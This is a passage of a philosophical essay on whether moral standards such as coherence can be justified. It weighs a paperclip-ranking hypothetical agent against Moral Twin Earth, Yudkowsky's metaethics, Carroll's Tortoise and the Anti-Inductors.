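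Horgan and Timmons were attacking naturalists who explain reference by causes, but Freiman (2014), in *Goodness and Moral Twin Earth*, thinks the example causes problems for several other kinds of naturalism too. It is also a problem for Yudkowsky, who has to say that if the visitor's moral question differs from ours, the two sides agree about every moral fact and only need a better translator. A commenter showed how unattractive this could be by giving the same argument to a slaveholder, who says that morality is about the proper relationship between the races, and that abolitionists don't really disagree with him because they are talking about something else, called abolitionism.

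Yudkowsky's reply to the slaveholder is that he thinks people can't fully state what they are asking when they ask what is right. The slaveholder and the abolitionist may therefore be asking the same question, and the slaveholder may have answered it wrongly. This seems true of many slaveholders, who defended slavery with false beliefs about the people they enslaved. Whether it is true of all of them depends on how similar people's moral thinking fundamentally is, and a commenter on *No License To Be Human* pointed out that this is an empirical question.

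Other philosophers deny that a difference in meaning rules out disagreement. Levy concludes that Horgan and Timmons's argument fails, and *Moral Kombat* argues that two people can genuinely disagree without meaning the same thing by their words. In its example, Sonya says that policies promoting gender inequality are wrong, and Kano, who comes from another world, says that they aren't. Even if Sonya and Kano use "wrong" for different properties, they might still be at odds, because she wants to get rid of the policies, he wants to keep them, and they can't both get their way.

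This reply may save the naturalist, but it weakens the claim that Claire needn't answer Oscar because he has changed the subject. Suppose they both sit on a committee choosing the moral code for a new school. Claire wants the clearer code and Oscar wants the one that leads to more paperclips. Even if they mean different things by "better", they still have to choose a code, and they can't decide which by translating each other's terms.

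How far Oscar resembles the visitor from Moral Twin Earth depends on what he does with his ranking. If he only records how many paperclips each morality leads to, he is not disagreeing with Claire. But if he urges people to adopt the moralities at the top of his list, and blames them when they refuse, he uses "better" much as other people do in moral argument, which makes it much harder to believe that he has only misunderstood the word.

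Even if Yudkowsky is right about what "moral" refers to, Oscar's mistake would be about language, and correcting it wouldn't change what he wants or show that it is irrational. But Yudkowsky's view would help Claire keep her own standard. When she asks which moralities are better, she isn't asking about paperclips, so the fact that someone could rank moralities by paperclips doesn't show that her answer is wrong.

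### What Achilles couldn't make the Tortoise accept

Claire might feel that unless she can convince Oscar, she has no right to her own view. Carroll, in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895), tells a story that makes this demand look unreasonable. Achilles shows the Tortoise a piece of reasoning from Euclid:

- A: Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- B: The two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
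- Z: The two sides of this triangle are equal to each other.

The Tortoise accepts A and B but not Z, and doesn't yet accept that Z must be true if A and B are. Achilles asks him to accept this too, and writes it down as C. The Tortoise accepts C but asks why he should then accept Z. Achilles has to add D, that if A, B and C are true then Z must be true. When the narrator comes back months later, the Tortoise thinks they have written down a thousand and one steps, with several million still to come.

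Achilles can't win because he turns each inference into another premise, and adding premises won't persuade someone who won't draw a conclusion from them. Few readers conclude from this that Euclid was unjustified. If a justification had to persuade everyone, including people who refuse to infer anything, nobody could justify any conclusion.

The story also shows why Claire can't improve Martin's morality just by adding a principle to it. Martin believes that all killing is wrong and that executions are killings, but he won't conclude that executions are wrong. If she persuades him that moral systems should be coherent, he may treat that principle as the Tortoise treated C, accepting it and still approving of executions.

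Oscar is less like the Tortoise than like another reader Achilles mentions, who accepts that Z would follow if A and B were true but doesn't believe A and B. Oscar can see that if coherence makes a morality better, the file-shredding town has a worse morality than its neighbour, but he rejects the premise about coherence. He makes ordinary inferences as readily as Claire does, and he needs them to make predictions about paperclips. People can refuse to rank moralities by coherence and still argue very well, which they couldn't do if they refused every inference.

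The Tortoise shows that Claire can be justified without first convincing everyone. But that point applies equally to every contested principle, including Oscar's, and she still has to explain what justifies her standard.

### Defending coherence by its coherence

Claire would most naturally explain her preference for coherent moralities by saying that it fits with many other things she cares about. She wants people to treat like cases alike, to know what they are committed to, and to have some guidance when they face a hard choice. If she stopped caring about coherence, she would have to revise a good deal of this. But her defence of coherence looks circular, because it relies on coherence with her other standards.

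Yudkowsky discusses a similar circle about induction, the practice of expecting the future to resemble the past. People trust induction partly because it has worked before, but that reason is itself inductive. He imagines Anti-Inductors, who think a coin is less likely to come up heads the more often it has done so. If someone objects that their method has never worked, they can reply that this is exactly why it should work now. Each side uses its own method to justify that method. Yudkowsky admits that he can't judge the matter from outside his own mind, but he thinks he is right and they are wrong. In his view, reflection improved human reasoning because people began with an instinct that was roughly right, and a mind that began completely wrong couldn't repair itself by reflecting.

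The circle would be vicious if Claire used it to convince someone who doubts that coherence matters. It can still be a useful check on her own views, because her standard could have failed it. Her preference for coherence doesn't clash with her deepest commitment, but it would have if she had grown up revering two sacred books that contradict each other and had cared above all about being faithful to both.

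Oscar's standard might fail its own test. Suppose we extend it from moral systems to standards for judging them, so that one standard is better than another if adopting it leads to more paperclips. If everyone adopted Oscar's standard, the ridicule might lead schools to switch to staples, and the number of paperclips ever made might fall from ten billion to eight billion. By his own measure, people should then adopt some other standard, possibly Claire's. His standard would be self-effacing, Parfit's term for a theory that implies people should believe a different one. Oscar could respond by keeping his standard secret. If the public instead liked the idea and began to collect paperclips, his standard would easily pass the test.

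| Standard | Judged by how well it fits its holder's other standards | Judged by how many paperclips its adoption leads to |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | Does well if its holder cares about things such as fairness and clear guidance | Depends on how people with coherent moralities use paperclips |
| Paperclips | Does well if its holder cares about nothing that conflicts with it | Depends on how people react to it |

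Oscar can therefore pass Claire's test as easily as she can, because if he cares only about paperclips, nothing else in his outlook conflicts with his standard. A commenter in a discussion of Yudkowsky's *The Bedrock of Morality* argued that such standards are not on a par with ours. He compared morality to counting sheep. Someone who watches them go past and recites "one, two, seventeen, six" isn't counting, because the numbers don't match the sheep. In the same way, he said, human morality approximates truths about how agents can achieve well-being and cooperation, and sorting pebbles doesn't. He also called morality a good move that helps to bring about more of itself. But Oscar doesn't measure success by well-being or cooperation, and a paperclip factory that spends its profits on more factories also brings about more of itself.

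The comparison with induction doesn't settle the matter either. The Anti-Inductors will make one false prediction after another, even if they take each failure as encouragement. But Oscar can know exactly what each morality would lead to, including how much suffering it would cause, and still rank the moralities by paperclips. A critic who calls his standard bad therefore can't support that judgement by pointing to errors in his predictions.

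So Claire may keep her standard, since Oscar has given her no reason, judged by her own views, to abandon it. But by the same reasoning Oscar may keep his, and so may a slaveholder with coherent standards. To criticise either of them, she must rely on her other moral convictions, as she did with Nora. If they reject those convictions, that doesn't by itself give her a reason to doubt them.

Hardly anyone who brings up paperclips in an argument about morality wants more of them. The person who tells Claire that "someone could as well say that only paperclips matter" is using Oscar as an example, to suggest that her standard is as arbitrary as Oscar's. Claire can ask this person whether it would bother him if his principles contradicted each other, and whether it would bother him if they led to fewer paperclips. If only the contradiction would bother him, he already has a reason to care about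 coherence and none to care about paperclips. If neither would bother him, she is back to arguing with someone like Martin, not someone like Oscar.
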